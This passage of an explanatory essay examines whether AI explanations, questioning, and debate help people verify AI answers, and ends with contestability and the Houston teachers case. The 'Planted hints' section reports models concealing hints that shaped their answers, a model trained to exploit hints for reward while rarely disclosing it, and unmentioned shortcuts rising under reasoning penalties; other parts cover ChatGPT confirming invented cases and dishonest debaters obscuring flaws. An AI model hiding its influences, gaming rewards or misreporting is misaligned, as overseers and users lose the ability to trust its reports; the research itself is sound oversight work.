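The form of the explanation mattered too. Some participants got the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", beside the maze. The list contained the same information as the line, but people had to trace it square by square. People who got the list accepted wrong answers more often than those who saw the line, and about as often as those who saw no explanation. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw it accepted none of the AI's wrong answers.

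People also checked more carefully when they could earn more money, accepting fewer wrong answers when a correctly solved maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned them one cent. In the last experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much of a reward people would give up to have the explanation. People gave up more in medium mazes than in small ones, and more for the line than for the written directions.

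These results suggest that overreliance isn't simply a fixed weakness of human thinking. But the maze explanations were unusually good, because each one showed a complete solution in which any mistake was visible. An AI that predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan can't give an explanation like that. The experiments also had low stakes and required no expertise, so it's unclear how well the results apply to a hospital, where a busy doctor has more reason to check the AI's output but less time to do it.

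### The theory that explanations must let people verify

Fok and Weld (2023) make this into a general theory in *In Search of Verifiability*, arguing that an explanation helps someone decide on a single case only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. The coloured line lets people verify the answer in the same way a certificate does.

Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out and draws the route. Without the drawing, a person can trust the AI blindly, ignore it, or solve the whole maze. With the drawing, they can accept the answer when the route is open and spend their effort on the mazes where it isn't. This can improve the result even if the AI is less accurate than the person. However, a route that goes through a wall doesn't prove the AI's answer wrong, because the maze may have another way out.

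Most explanations in experiments don't let people check an AI's answer without doing the task themselves. Fok and Weld compare two examples of highlighted text. In the first, an AI answers "Ulm" when asked where Albert Einstein was born, and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. A person can check the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, an AI labels a film review positive and highlights the opening, where the reviewer is stunned by the special effects. Those words are positive, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. A person would have to read the rest of the review to find the mistake, which is the work the AI was supposed to save them.

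Similarly, a list of the facts that raised the score for coeliac disease would look sensible to the doctor whether or not her patient had the disease, but the old biopsy report is more like the sentence about Ulm.

Fok and Weld support the theory with a table of 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation did not let people verify the AI's answer, and the team did not achieve complementary performance, which means outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone. In five, including the mazes and several kinds of question answering, the explanation did let people verify the answer, and the team achieved complementary performance. In the remaining three, the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and the team achieved complementary performance both with and without it. Two of these three results come from Bansal and colleagues.

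### Is the theory circular?

Fok and Weld admit that their theory may seem self-evident. They define verification as determining whether an answer is correct, so the theory can sound like the claim that explanations help people recognize correct answers when they help people recognize correct answers. The table doesn't fully remove this worry, because Fok and Weld decided which explanations enabled verification after the experiments were published, and it is easier to see how an explanation could have helped once you know that it did.

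One of the five successes, an experiment in which people answered quiz questions with the help of a search system, is also doubtful. Bansal and colleagues had earlier listed it among the experiments without complementary performance, because the system reportedly outperformed top trivia players and the experimenters did not report its exact accuracy on the questions they used. Fok and Weld both co-authored that earlier paper.

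The theory stops being circular if someone estimates how easy an explanation is to check before seeing whether it helps. A researcher could time people as they check answers with the explanation, time others as they solve the problem without it, and use the difference to predict whether the explanation will help. Vasconcelos and colleagues came close to this when they compared the coloured line with the written directions. They registered their prediction in advance, both explanations described the same routes, and the one that was harder to check led to more overreliance.

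Fok and Weld also make testable predictions. If the task is to find which of three exits has the shortest route, they expect that drawing only the route to the exit the AI recommends will not help, because the person would still have to find the other two. They expect that drawing the shortest route to each exit will help.

The results for small and medium mazes count against a simple version of the theory, in which an explanation reduces overreliance whenever it makes an answer verifiable. The coloured line was at least as easy to check in these mazes as in the large ones, yet it didn't reduce overreliance. An explanation also has to make checking much easier than doing the task alone, and people need a reason to check. Fok and Weld allow for this when they write about reducing the effort of verification. The same explanation can therefore help a beginner but not an expert who sees the answer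 at once.

Explanations by example are a harder case. One of the experiments in the table showed people images similar to the one they had to classify. Fok and Weld mark these examples as not enabling verification, but elsewhere they cite the same experiment as evidence that explanations can reveal an AI's errors. Suppose an AI identifies a bird as a particular species of sparrow and shows three photographs of that species. The photographs don't prove that the AI is right, but a person can compare the beaks and may notice that the bird's is different. If this comparison counts as verification, the table is wrong about the experiment; otherwise, explanations can help people catch errors without enabling verification.

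Fok and Weld answer that verification is a matter of degree, which seems right. Photographs of similar birds help people verify an answer more than a list of influential facts does, but less than a route through a maze does. The theory then becomes less precise, because it no longer sorts explanations into those that work and those that don't. Designers can still usefully ask how much work an explanation saves someone checking the answer.

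### What counts as relying too much

Most of these experiments count accepting a wrong recommendation as a mistake. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and think it is a poor standard for judging people. They imagine two identical loan applications. The AI recommends approving both, and a bank employee approves them. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the outcome-graded standard, the employee was right to rely on the AI for the first loan and wrong to rely on it for the second, although nobody could have told the applications apart.

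They prefer a standard they call strategy-graded reliance, under which people should follow the AI when, given what they know at the time, they can expect it to do better than they would. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time should generally follow an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, even though it will occasionally be wrong. What people know can include the AI's record, features of the case, and the explanation. An experienced photographer trusts a camera's automatic exposure but overrides it in snow.

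Outcome-graded reliance can also look perfect when the results are poor. In another of their examples, two people have to sort images into 1,000 categories with an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. Thanks to good explanations, both can always tell when it is right. When it isn't, they classify the image themselves, which one of them does correctly 80 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. Their overall scores are:

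- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82
- 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

Two people who both rely on the AI exactly when they should can still differ widely in how many images they get right, because after catching a mistake they may have to find the right answer themselves.

The strategy-graded standard is fairer to the people in these experiments, many of whom accepted wrong answers for sensible reasons, but it is less suitable for judging explanations. An explanation is supposed to give people information that changes which answers they should accept. A hospital that buys a system that explains its diagnoses will want to know how many wrong diagnoses doctors still accept, even if every doctor who accepted one behaved reasonably. The number of accepted mistakes is the right measure for this, provided that the hospital also counts the correct diagnoses that doctors reject.

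### Does it matter whether the explanation is faithful?

If the theory is right, an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. Like the biopsy report, the route through the maze is good evidence however the AI arrived at its answer, whereas a printout of the AI's weights would be faithful but useless for checking that answer. Fok and Weld conclude that verifiability matters more than faithfulness. They limit this conclusion to isolated decisions and accept that faithful explanations can help developers find faults in a model, or help users learn over time what it can do.

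Fok and Weld themselves mention an exception. Suppose an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor would then have good reason to doubt the diagnosis, but only if the mark really influenced it. If the highlighting is unfaithful, she may reject a sound diagnosis because of a fault in the explanation.

Fok and Weld think that such catches are rare in practice. An AI can be wrong for a reason that looks sound, as with the film review, and then the explanation doesn't help anyone spot the mistake. It can also be right for a bad reason, for example if the patient has cancer but the AI relied on the wrong part of the scan. The doctor then learns not to trust the AI but still has to make the diagnosis from scratch.

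### Explanations from language models

The systems in the experiments from around 2020 mostly chose between a few fixed answers and explained their choices by highlighting words or listing factors. A language model can write a paragraph of reasons for almost any answer, and usually does so without being asked. This makes its explanations more informative and possibly more persuasive.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) gave 80 people human-written claims designed to be hard to check. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. Some participants saw only the claims, some could also read ten relevant Wikipedia passages, and some read a short verdict and explanation by GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model that had been given the same passages.

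People judged claims more accurately when they read either passages or the model's explanations. Accuracy rose from 59 per cent to 73 with the passages and 74 with the explanations. People took about one minute per claim with an explanation, compared with two and a half with the passages. When the model's verdict was right, people who read its explanation were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 79 for those who read the passages. But when the verdict was wrong, they were right only 35 per cent of the time, compared with 54 for those who read the passages and 49 for those who had no help. The model's own verdicts were right for 78 per cent of the claims, so people with its explanations did slightly worse than the model alone.

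When people resisted a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. In one case, GPT-3.5 rejected a claim that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. Its explanation was that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. One participant remarked that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim.

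Giving people the passages along with the explanation did not clearly help. They took slightly longer than with the passages alone, and they were right 43 per cent of the time when the model was wrong. Explanations of both sides, meant to reduce overreliance, raised accuracy to 56 per cent when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87 to 73 per cent when the single explanation was right.

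In this comparison, people who read the explanation also saw the model's verdict, while people who read the passages did not. The verdict alone might have misled those who read the explanation, but Si and colleagues had no group that saw only a verdict to test this. Each of their groups also had just 16 people.

A larger experiment fills this gap. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people each answer eight yes-or-no or two-way factual questions with help from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Theta's answers came from ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity, both using GPT-4o. Half of the answers were wrong, though participants did not know this. Each answer appeared alone, with an explanation, with links to three sources, or with both. People accepted the answers at these rates:

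| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

When Theta gave an answer without an explanation, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This is probably because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong on their own, so Theta's wrong answers often matched what participants already believed.

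Explanations made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues had found the same pattern with much simpler systems. Explanations also discouraged people from looking further. When the answer was right and had no sources, 71 per cent of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question when they saw the answer alone, compared with 28 per cent when they saw an explanation.

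Sources alone led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. This is roughly what Fok and Weld would predict, since a page with the relevant figure lets people verify the answer. The size of the effect is surprising, because people opened a source only about a quarter of the time. The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, but language models sometimes cite pages that don't support what they say, and people who rarely open the links would not notice.

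Here too, people accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. One supported the answer that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Kim and colleagues didn't insert the contradictions themselves, and there were only three, so something else about those questions may have played a part. If the result holds, a model that contradicts itself less often gives people fewer chances to notice the mistakes it still makes.

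### Does the pattern hold in 2026?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their meta-analysis for generative AI. AI agents now find and read the studies, extract the results and update the analysis as new work appears. In October 2026 it contained 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new since the earlier review. People with AI help again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. They again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35, so complementary performance was still not the norm even with more capable AI.

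The finding on explanations has changed. In the new data, AI help improved people's performance over working alone by more when the AI gave an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues do not report a similar advantage when they compare the person and AI together with whichever of them performs better alone.

This could mean that explanations from language models help people judge answers better than highlighted words did. But the same result would appear if explanations only made people agree more often with an AI that is better than they are, as in the invented example with 90 right answers. We can't tell from the analysis which reading is right, because it compares different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways, such as the task or the participants. The researchers also tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and they describe these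 results as exploratory. Since they included only peer-reviewed work, many of the experiments probably used models well behind the best available in late 2026.

To tell the two readings apart, researchers need to measure how well the AI does alone, and to report how often people accept its right answers separately from how often they accept its wrong ones. Of the 451 experiments that compared people with and without AI help, only 54 also measured the AI alone.

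## Can questioning an AI show whether it is right?

In most of these experiments, people read an explanation once and could not reply to it. Someone who doubts a colleague's diagnosis usually asks questions, and people can question a language model too. Some researchers think that being able to do so makes up for much of what people cannot see inside the model.

### People are black boxes too

Nick Chater and Simon Myers argue for this view in an article for Warwick Business School. Nobody can inspect the roughly 100 trillion connections in another person's brain, and people have little insight into their own. They still manage to deal with one another by asking for reasons, asking what would change if an assumption changed, and pointing out contradictions. Chater and Myers propose treating AI systems the same way, an approach they call interactive explainability and develop in a 2024 paper,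 also called *Interactive explainability*. Chater belongs to TANGO, an EU-funded project on how people and AI systems can make decisions together.

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) analysed 398 explanation dialogues from sources such as journalists' interviews, Supreme Court transcripts and chatbot logs. They found that people moved back and forth between asking for an explanation and arguing with it, and that one explanation could contain several arguments.

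Chater and Myers list five kinds of probe. Suppose the doctor can type questions to the system that diagnosed coeliac disease:

- She changes an assumption, asking what the diagnosis would be if the patient's iron had risen on the tablets.
- She asks for a justification. The reply lists the low iron, the sister's thyroid disease and long-standing diarrhoea.
- She checks related answers for consistency by asking for a summary of the patient's symptoms. The summary doesn't mention diarrhoea.
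- She continues for a while, through tests, diet and family history, to see whether later answers still fit earlier ones.
- She cross-examines the system, pointing out that diarrhoea was among the reasons but not in the summary, and asks which is right.

Her questions have turned up a real fault. Either the summary left out a symptom, or the system took one from somewhere else, perhaps another patient's record. She has to open the record to find out which. In either case the patient may have coeliac disease, because he still has low iron and the tablets haven't worked. If all the answers had agreed, she would have learned only that the system was consistent. A contradiction proves that at least one statement is false, but only evidence from outside the conversation can show which one it is or that the others are true.

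If an AI system changes its answer when challenged, that doesn't prove much either. Wang, Yue and Sun (2023), in *Can ChatGPT Defend Its Belief in Truth?*, argued with an early version of ChatGPT about questions it had answered correctly. It often gave up the right answer, even when the objections were absurd.

A challenge reveals more about whether an answer is right when the system sticks to its right answers much more often than its wrong ones. In an invented example, a system is right about 80 of 100 questions, and a user asks "are you sure?" after each answer. If the system sticks to 90 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones, it keeps 72 right answers and 12 wrong ones. The answers it keeps are then right 86 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent before the challenge. It also gives up 8 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so the user can't assume that an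 abandoned answer was wrong. If the system instead sticks to 90 per cent of both kinds, it keeps 72 right answers and 18 wrong ones, which is still 80 per cent right, so the user learns nothing by asking.

Chater and Myers warn that a capable system may pass all these checks and still be unreliable in ways that matter, and that a coherent one may be trying to deceive the user. Engineers can also build in coherence. In *Maintaining Coherence in Explainable AI*, Dix, Turchi and colleagues (2025) suggest ways to keep a system's explanations consistent over time, or to highlight when and why an old explanation seems not to fit a new decision. Highlighting the mismatch would help someone like the doctor, but fitting new explanations to old ones could make contradictions rarer without making the explanations truer.

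People may also trust an AI for reasons unrelated to whether it is right. According to CORDIS's *It takes two to tango*, the EU's report on the TANGO project, early studies suggest that people trust an AI's decisions more when those decisions seem deliberate. A long, patient exchange could make even a wrong answer seem deliberate.

### Does an AI's account of its reasoning match what it did?

When the doctor asks the system why it diagnosed coeliac disease, she can check any evidence it gives against the record. A language model's account of its own reasoning is harder to check.

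Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own answer is not an explanation in the usual sense. A model writes an answer by predicting one piece of text after another. When the user asks why it gave that answer, the model runs again and predicts text that suits the new question. It does not look up the weights, training data or internal activity that produced the first answer. Sarkar calls the result an "exoplanation", because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. The same holds if the user asks for the answer and the explanation together.

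Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real. It replied that they were, and that they could be found in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. Its answers were consistent but false, and the lawyers could have discovered this by searching either database.

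Sarkar assumes that a model has no access to what happened when it produced its first answer, which is probably too strong. While writing, a language model draws on internal results it computed for the earlier text, and some of these could carry information about why it answered as it did. But a model could have that information and still report it inaccurately. Sarkar also thinks a model's explanations can be useful if users don't mistake them for descriptions of how it produced the answer. For example, a system could say that it can't explain its own behaviour and then offer arguments for and against its answer.

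*Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) adds a philosophical objection. Explaining a decision by giving the decision-maker's reasons assumes that the decision-maker has recognizable concerns and beliefs, and the paper argues that black-box models don't. It recommends describing the causes of an output instead, because users who think they are being given reasons may rely on the system too much.

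People's accounts of themselves have similar faults. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether it could have mattered, almost all said no. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means making up a plausible account without intending to mislead.

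Chater and Myers conclude that people can cope with one another's confabulation because they test what others say, and that people could test what AI systems say in the same way. They acknowledge that the parallel is limited because people have much less basis for guessing what might have moved a language model. People can guess fairly well what might have moved another person because they have similar bodies, a shared evolutionary history and many experiences in common.

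### Planted hints

Researchers have run something like the stocking experiment on language models. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. The hint might be a remark that an expert favours answer C, or hidden data that seems to contain the answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check whether the model's chain of thought mentions the hint.

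In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, mentioned hints that changed their answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models were not just being brief. The researchers also trained a model in settings where it could earn rewards by exploiting a planted hint. The model learned to do so, but in most settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time.

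In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 models with public weights, most of them newer. Averaged over the hints, the rate at which models acknowledged a hint's influence ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Low rates are therefore not inevitable, but a user can't assume that a newer or larger model will disclose what influenced it more often.

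The models mentioned hints that pushed them to be consistent with an earlier answer least often, 35.5 per cent of the time. This matters for anyone who uses consistency as a test, since a model may repeat an answer because it gave that answer before, and then give other reasons for it.

Using a keyword search, Young also found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of their chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of their final answers. Young takes this as a sign that the models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it. But final answers are usually much shorter, so the models may have left the hint out for brevity. Either way, someone who reads only the answer probably won't learn about the hint.

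These percentages are approximate because deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint takes judgment. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

The kind of hint also matters. *Unspoken Hints* (2025) finds that models often use a bare answer without mentioning it, but are more likely to mention a hint given as an equation. It attributes this to complex hints forcing the model to reason explicitly. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6 per cent of the harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of the helpful ones. If this holds more widely, people who read the reasoning would notice many bad influences, even though the reasoning is far from complete.

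*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning a hint the model used, because the steps it does include may still have led to the answer. The experiments used small models, with about three to eight billion weights, so the results may not apply to the largest systems. The paper is right that an incomplete account need not be false. But someone checking an answer would want to know if the model had copied it from a hint, even if the rest of the account was accurate.

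Some kinds of training can make these omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

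These experiments test what a model mentions in its reasoning without being asked, which may differ from how it answers a direct question. But the researchers learned that the hint mattered by comparing the model's answers with and without it, which didn't require asking the model about itself. A user can often do the same. If the doctor wants to know whether the sister's thyroid disease affected the diagnosis, she can delete that detail from the record and start a new conversation. Models vary a little between runs, so she should try this several times. If the diagnosis keeps changing when the detail is missing, the detail mattered, whatever explanation the system gives.

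### Does probing an AI help people decide?

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested whether this kind of probing improves decisions in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*. Participants predicted whether a defendant would break the terms of pretrial release, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or which of five professions a short biography described. Each task had 1,296 participants in six groups, and each person judged 20 cases.

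Some participants saw the AI's prediction with the most important facts or words highlighted. Others could also change the input, for instance by making a defendant older with a slider or deleting a word from a biography, and see whether the prediction changed. This was closer to asking "what if?" than to having a conversation.

Being able to experiment didn't significantly improve people's accuracy, and it didn't make them accept fewer wrong predictions. But on the two tasks about defendants, people who could experiment while they decided were more likely to say the AI's help was useful. People who used the interactive tools took longer, about 12 minutes compared with 7.

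The tools may also have drawn people's attention to the wrong facts. On the pretrial task, people who had used them were more likely to say that age and type of offence had influenced their decisions, and less likely to name the three most predictive facts, all about the defendant's past record. On the reoffending task, they named race and sex more often. Liu and colleagues suspect that the tools reinforced people's existing biases, though they note that race was statistically predictive in that data set.

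Some people also didn't know what to do with the tools. In a pilot study with 15 participants, some ignored the tools and others played with them at length. One participant said, "I know how it works, but I don't know what I should do."

The AI was a simple linear model, and the sliders showed exactly how its prediction would change, so unfaithful explanations can't account for the result. Participants could learn what the model would predict for an older defendant, but they learned little from this about whether the defendant they were assessing would turn up in court. The experiment therefore supports Fok and Weld's view that an explanation has to help people verify the answer.

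Conversation may be more useful for judging a model as a whole. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), people read explanations of several models' outputs and then discussed them with an expert. After the discussion, they were better at picking the most accurate of three models. However, the expert was a person who understood the explanations, not the AI itself.

### Two AI systems and a weaker judge

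The doctor had to think of all the questions herself. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI Safety via Debate*, proposed giving that job to a second AI. Two systems defend different answers and take turns making short statements. A judge who knows less than either of them picks the winner, and developers train both systems to win. Irving and his colleagues hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to refute.

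Chess shows why debate might work. A proof that White can force a win from some position would have to list a reply to every move Black could make, then to every move after that, and so on. The list would be far too long to read. In a debate, one side plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge only has to follow a single game. If White can force a win, a perfect player will win that game as White whatever Black does.

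Irving and colleagues make this precise using complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. A judge who can do only quick calculations can check a proposed solution to any problem in a class called NP, such as graph colouring. The same judge can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger, by watching two perfect debaters.

A debater using ordinary language can avoid being refuted by being vague. Suppose one system argues that a patient's iron is low because of a bleeding ulcer, caused by painkillers he started taking in March. It writes that his iron fell "recently". "Recently" has to mean after March if the painkillers are the cause, but before March to explain a low reading from January. Whenever the other side attacks one meaning, the system can switch to the other.

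In *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) found that people playing the dishonest side in trial debates used ambiguity in this way. Their remedy was a form of cross-examination in which a debater may question a copy of its opponent as it was when it made a statement. The copy has not seen the later arguments, so it can't adjust its answer to fit them. If the copy says that "recently" means after March, the January reading counts against the ulcer, and if it says before March, the painkillers can't be the cause.

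Developers can easily return an AI system to an earlier state. A lawyer can't do this with a witness, though courts sometimes keep witnesses apart for a similar reason. Cross-examination still exposes only inconsistency, but in a debate that inconsistency can decide which side wins.

### Arguments with too many steps

Barnes and Christiano soon found a problem that cross-examination doesn't solve (*Debate Update: Obfuscated Arguments Problem*, 2020). A dishonest debater can make an argument with so many steps that neither side knows where the mistake is.

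For example, take a 600-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A standard test quickly shows that it isn't prime but doesn't reveal the factors, and finding them would take far too long with known methods on ordinary computers. The dishonest side claims that the number is prime. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and states that none of the ranges contains a factor.

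The honest side knows that one of these statements is false but not which. It picks a range to challenge, and the dishonest side divides that range into 1,000 smaller ones. They continue until they reach a single division that the judge can do. That division almost certainly leaves a remainder, so the dishonest side seems to be right. Cross-examining the dishonest side doesn't help, because it doesn't know where the factors are either.

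In this case, the honest side could win by explaining the standard test to the judge. Many questions in science or medicine have no such test. An expert may be confident that a long argument is wrong because its conclusion conflicts with everything else they know, but still not find the faulty step.

### Experiments with human judges

Early experiments on debate with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people read long passages and wrote arguments for a right answer and a wrong one. Judges who saw both arguments but had not read the full passage were no more accurate than judges who saw no arguments, although short extracts that people had chosen from the text did help. A second paper that year, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension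 Questions*, added a round of counter-arguments and again found no benefit.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) obtained a better result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The debaters were again people who had read the story, and the judges saw only the arguments and short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. Other judges talked instead to a single "consultant", who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultation, and debates were about a third shorter.

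Debate and consultation also misled judges for different reasons. In 46 per cent of the cases where a debate misled the judge, the honest debater had made a mistake. In 52 per cent of the cases where a consultation misled the judge, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. Greater skill should therefore make debate more accurate but could make consultation less accurate. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no clear advantage.

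Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used stronger AI debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who had neither the story nor a debate. The accuracy of weaker language models acting as judges rose from 48 to 76 per cent. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, the judges became more accurate, as Michael and colleagues had predicted.

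In these two experiments, questioning and argument helped people find the truth, but the judges had something to check. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a tool marked which quotations appeared in the story, so the judge could tell if a debater had invented one. This fits Parrish and colleagues' finding that short extracts helped when arguments did not. The experiments also gave the judges one right answer and one wrong one. In real use, both debaters could be wrong, and a judge who had to pick a winner would then accept a wrong answer.

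Debate seems to help less when the debaters can't quote from a text hidden from the judge. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models to judge stronger ones. Judges did better with a debate than on their own when only the debaters could read the source text. Results were mixed on other tasks, including mathematics and logic, where judges saw the same material as the debaters. On every kind of task, judges did better with debate than with consultation when the consultant had to argue for an answer chosen at random.

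In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change, topics on which many people already have strong views. Participants first talked either to two AI systems on opposite sides or to just one. Those who talked to two systems were 4 to 10 per cent more accurate. People with mainstream beliefs benefited most, but debate also helped sceptics.

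### Making the flaw someone else's problem

The judges in these experiments can read a handful of quotations in a few minutes, so the experiments don't deal with arguments that have too many steps to check. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) addresses that problem by giving the two systems different jobs, so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw.

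One system, the prover, makes a claim and breaks it into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true. The prover has to pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim until they reach a claim a judge can check.

In the example of the 600-digit number, the prover claims that the number is prime because none of the 1,000 ranges contains a factor. The estimator can't find the factor, so it gives each range a 99.9 per cent chance of containing none. To win, the prover has to show that one of these estimates is badly wrong. It can do this only by finding the factor, which would show that the number isn't prime. A dishonest prover therefore gains nothing by making an argument so long that even it can't find the mistake.

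Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover can win this kind of debate without much more computing power than its opponent. The result requires the argument to be stable, meaning that its conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. Suppose a claim depends on 1,000 independent steps. If each step is certain, the claim is too, but if each is 99.9 per cent likely, the claim has only about a 37 per cent chance of being true (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). An honest prover may be unable to show that such small differences matter, and could then fail to establish a true claim. The protocol still discourages dishonest arguments in such cases.

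The proof assumes idealized players, and training may not produce systems that play this well. It also assumes that the judge can reliably check the smallest claims. In the ulcer debate, these might be about the date on a blood test, which the doctor can look up, or about whether a faint mark on a scan is an ulcer, which two specialists might disagree about.

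## What must a person be told to contest an AI decision?

People subject to an AI decision can rarely question the system, consult the record or overrule the result, as the doctor could. A bank, a school district or a court chooses the system, and the applicant, teacher or defendant learns the result. Contestability is the practical ability of an affected person to dispute a decision and have it corrected. It requires someone who will hear the objection and can change the outcome. It also requires information, and how much depends on what the person wants to dispute.

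### Four things to attack

Suppose a bank's program refuses a woman a loan (the numbers are invented). The program gives her two points for every €1,000 she earns a year and four for every year in her current job. It takes off 12 for each missed payment on her record, and another 12 if she lives in certain postcodes. Anyone with at least 60 points gets the loan. She earns €30,000, has been in her job for three years, has one missed payment and lives in one of those postcodes. Her score is 60 + 12 − 12 − 12 = 48.

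She could dispute the data. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, she should have 60 points and the loan. To find the mistake, she needs to know what facts the bank held about her and where it got them. She doesn't need the formula, though it helps to know that missed payments count.

She could challenge the rule by arguing, for example, that postcodes are a poor guide to who repays, or that the deduction mostly affects an ethnic minority. She would need to know which factors count and by how much. She would also need evidence about other people, such as how often customers in those postcodes default, because she cannot establish either point from her own file.

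She could accept the data and the rule but argue that the bank misapplied the rule to her. The program might have counted the same missed payment twice, which she can only show by redoing the calculation. Or the bank may have a policy of ignoring payments that customers missed because its website was down, in which case she needs the text of the policy.

Finally, she could challenge the bank's authority to use the program at all, for example because the law requires a person to make the decision. For this she needs to know that a program was involved, what part any employee played, and which law the bank relies on, but she doesn't need to know anything about postcodes.

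### The Houston teachers

Between 2011 and 2015, the Houston school district rated many of its teachers with an algorithm owned by a private company, SAS. The algorithm compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's pupils with the statewide average, then divided the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A score below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five ratings. In 2012 the district made low scores a ground for not renewing a teacher's contract, and aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

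SAS treated the software as a trade secret and withheld it from both the teachers and the district. The district admitted that it never checked the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher would get, but could not reproduce the scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a lawsuit by nine teachers and their union, a federal court in Texas considered whether the district had denied the teachers due process, the fair procedure that the US Constitution requires before a government takes away a protected job. Teachers facing dismissal have a right to know the cause in enough detail to show any error in it. Judge Stephen Smith compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over a drug test. The controllers knew the laboratory's general methods and had cross-examined its director,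 but their urine samples no longer existed. An appeals court held that they should have had the chance to test the samples themselves. The Houston teachers also had a general description of the method but no way to repeat the test.

The teachers were worse off than the controllers in that their scores depended on one another. The district had told them that correcting one score would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which would cost money and might change all the other scores. Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data behind everyone else's.

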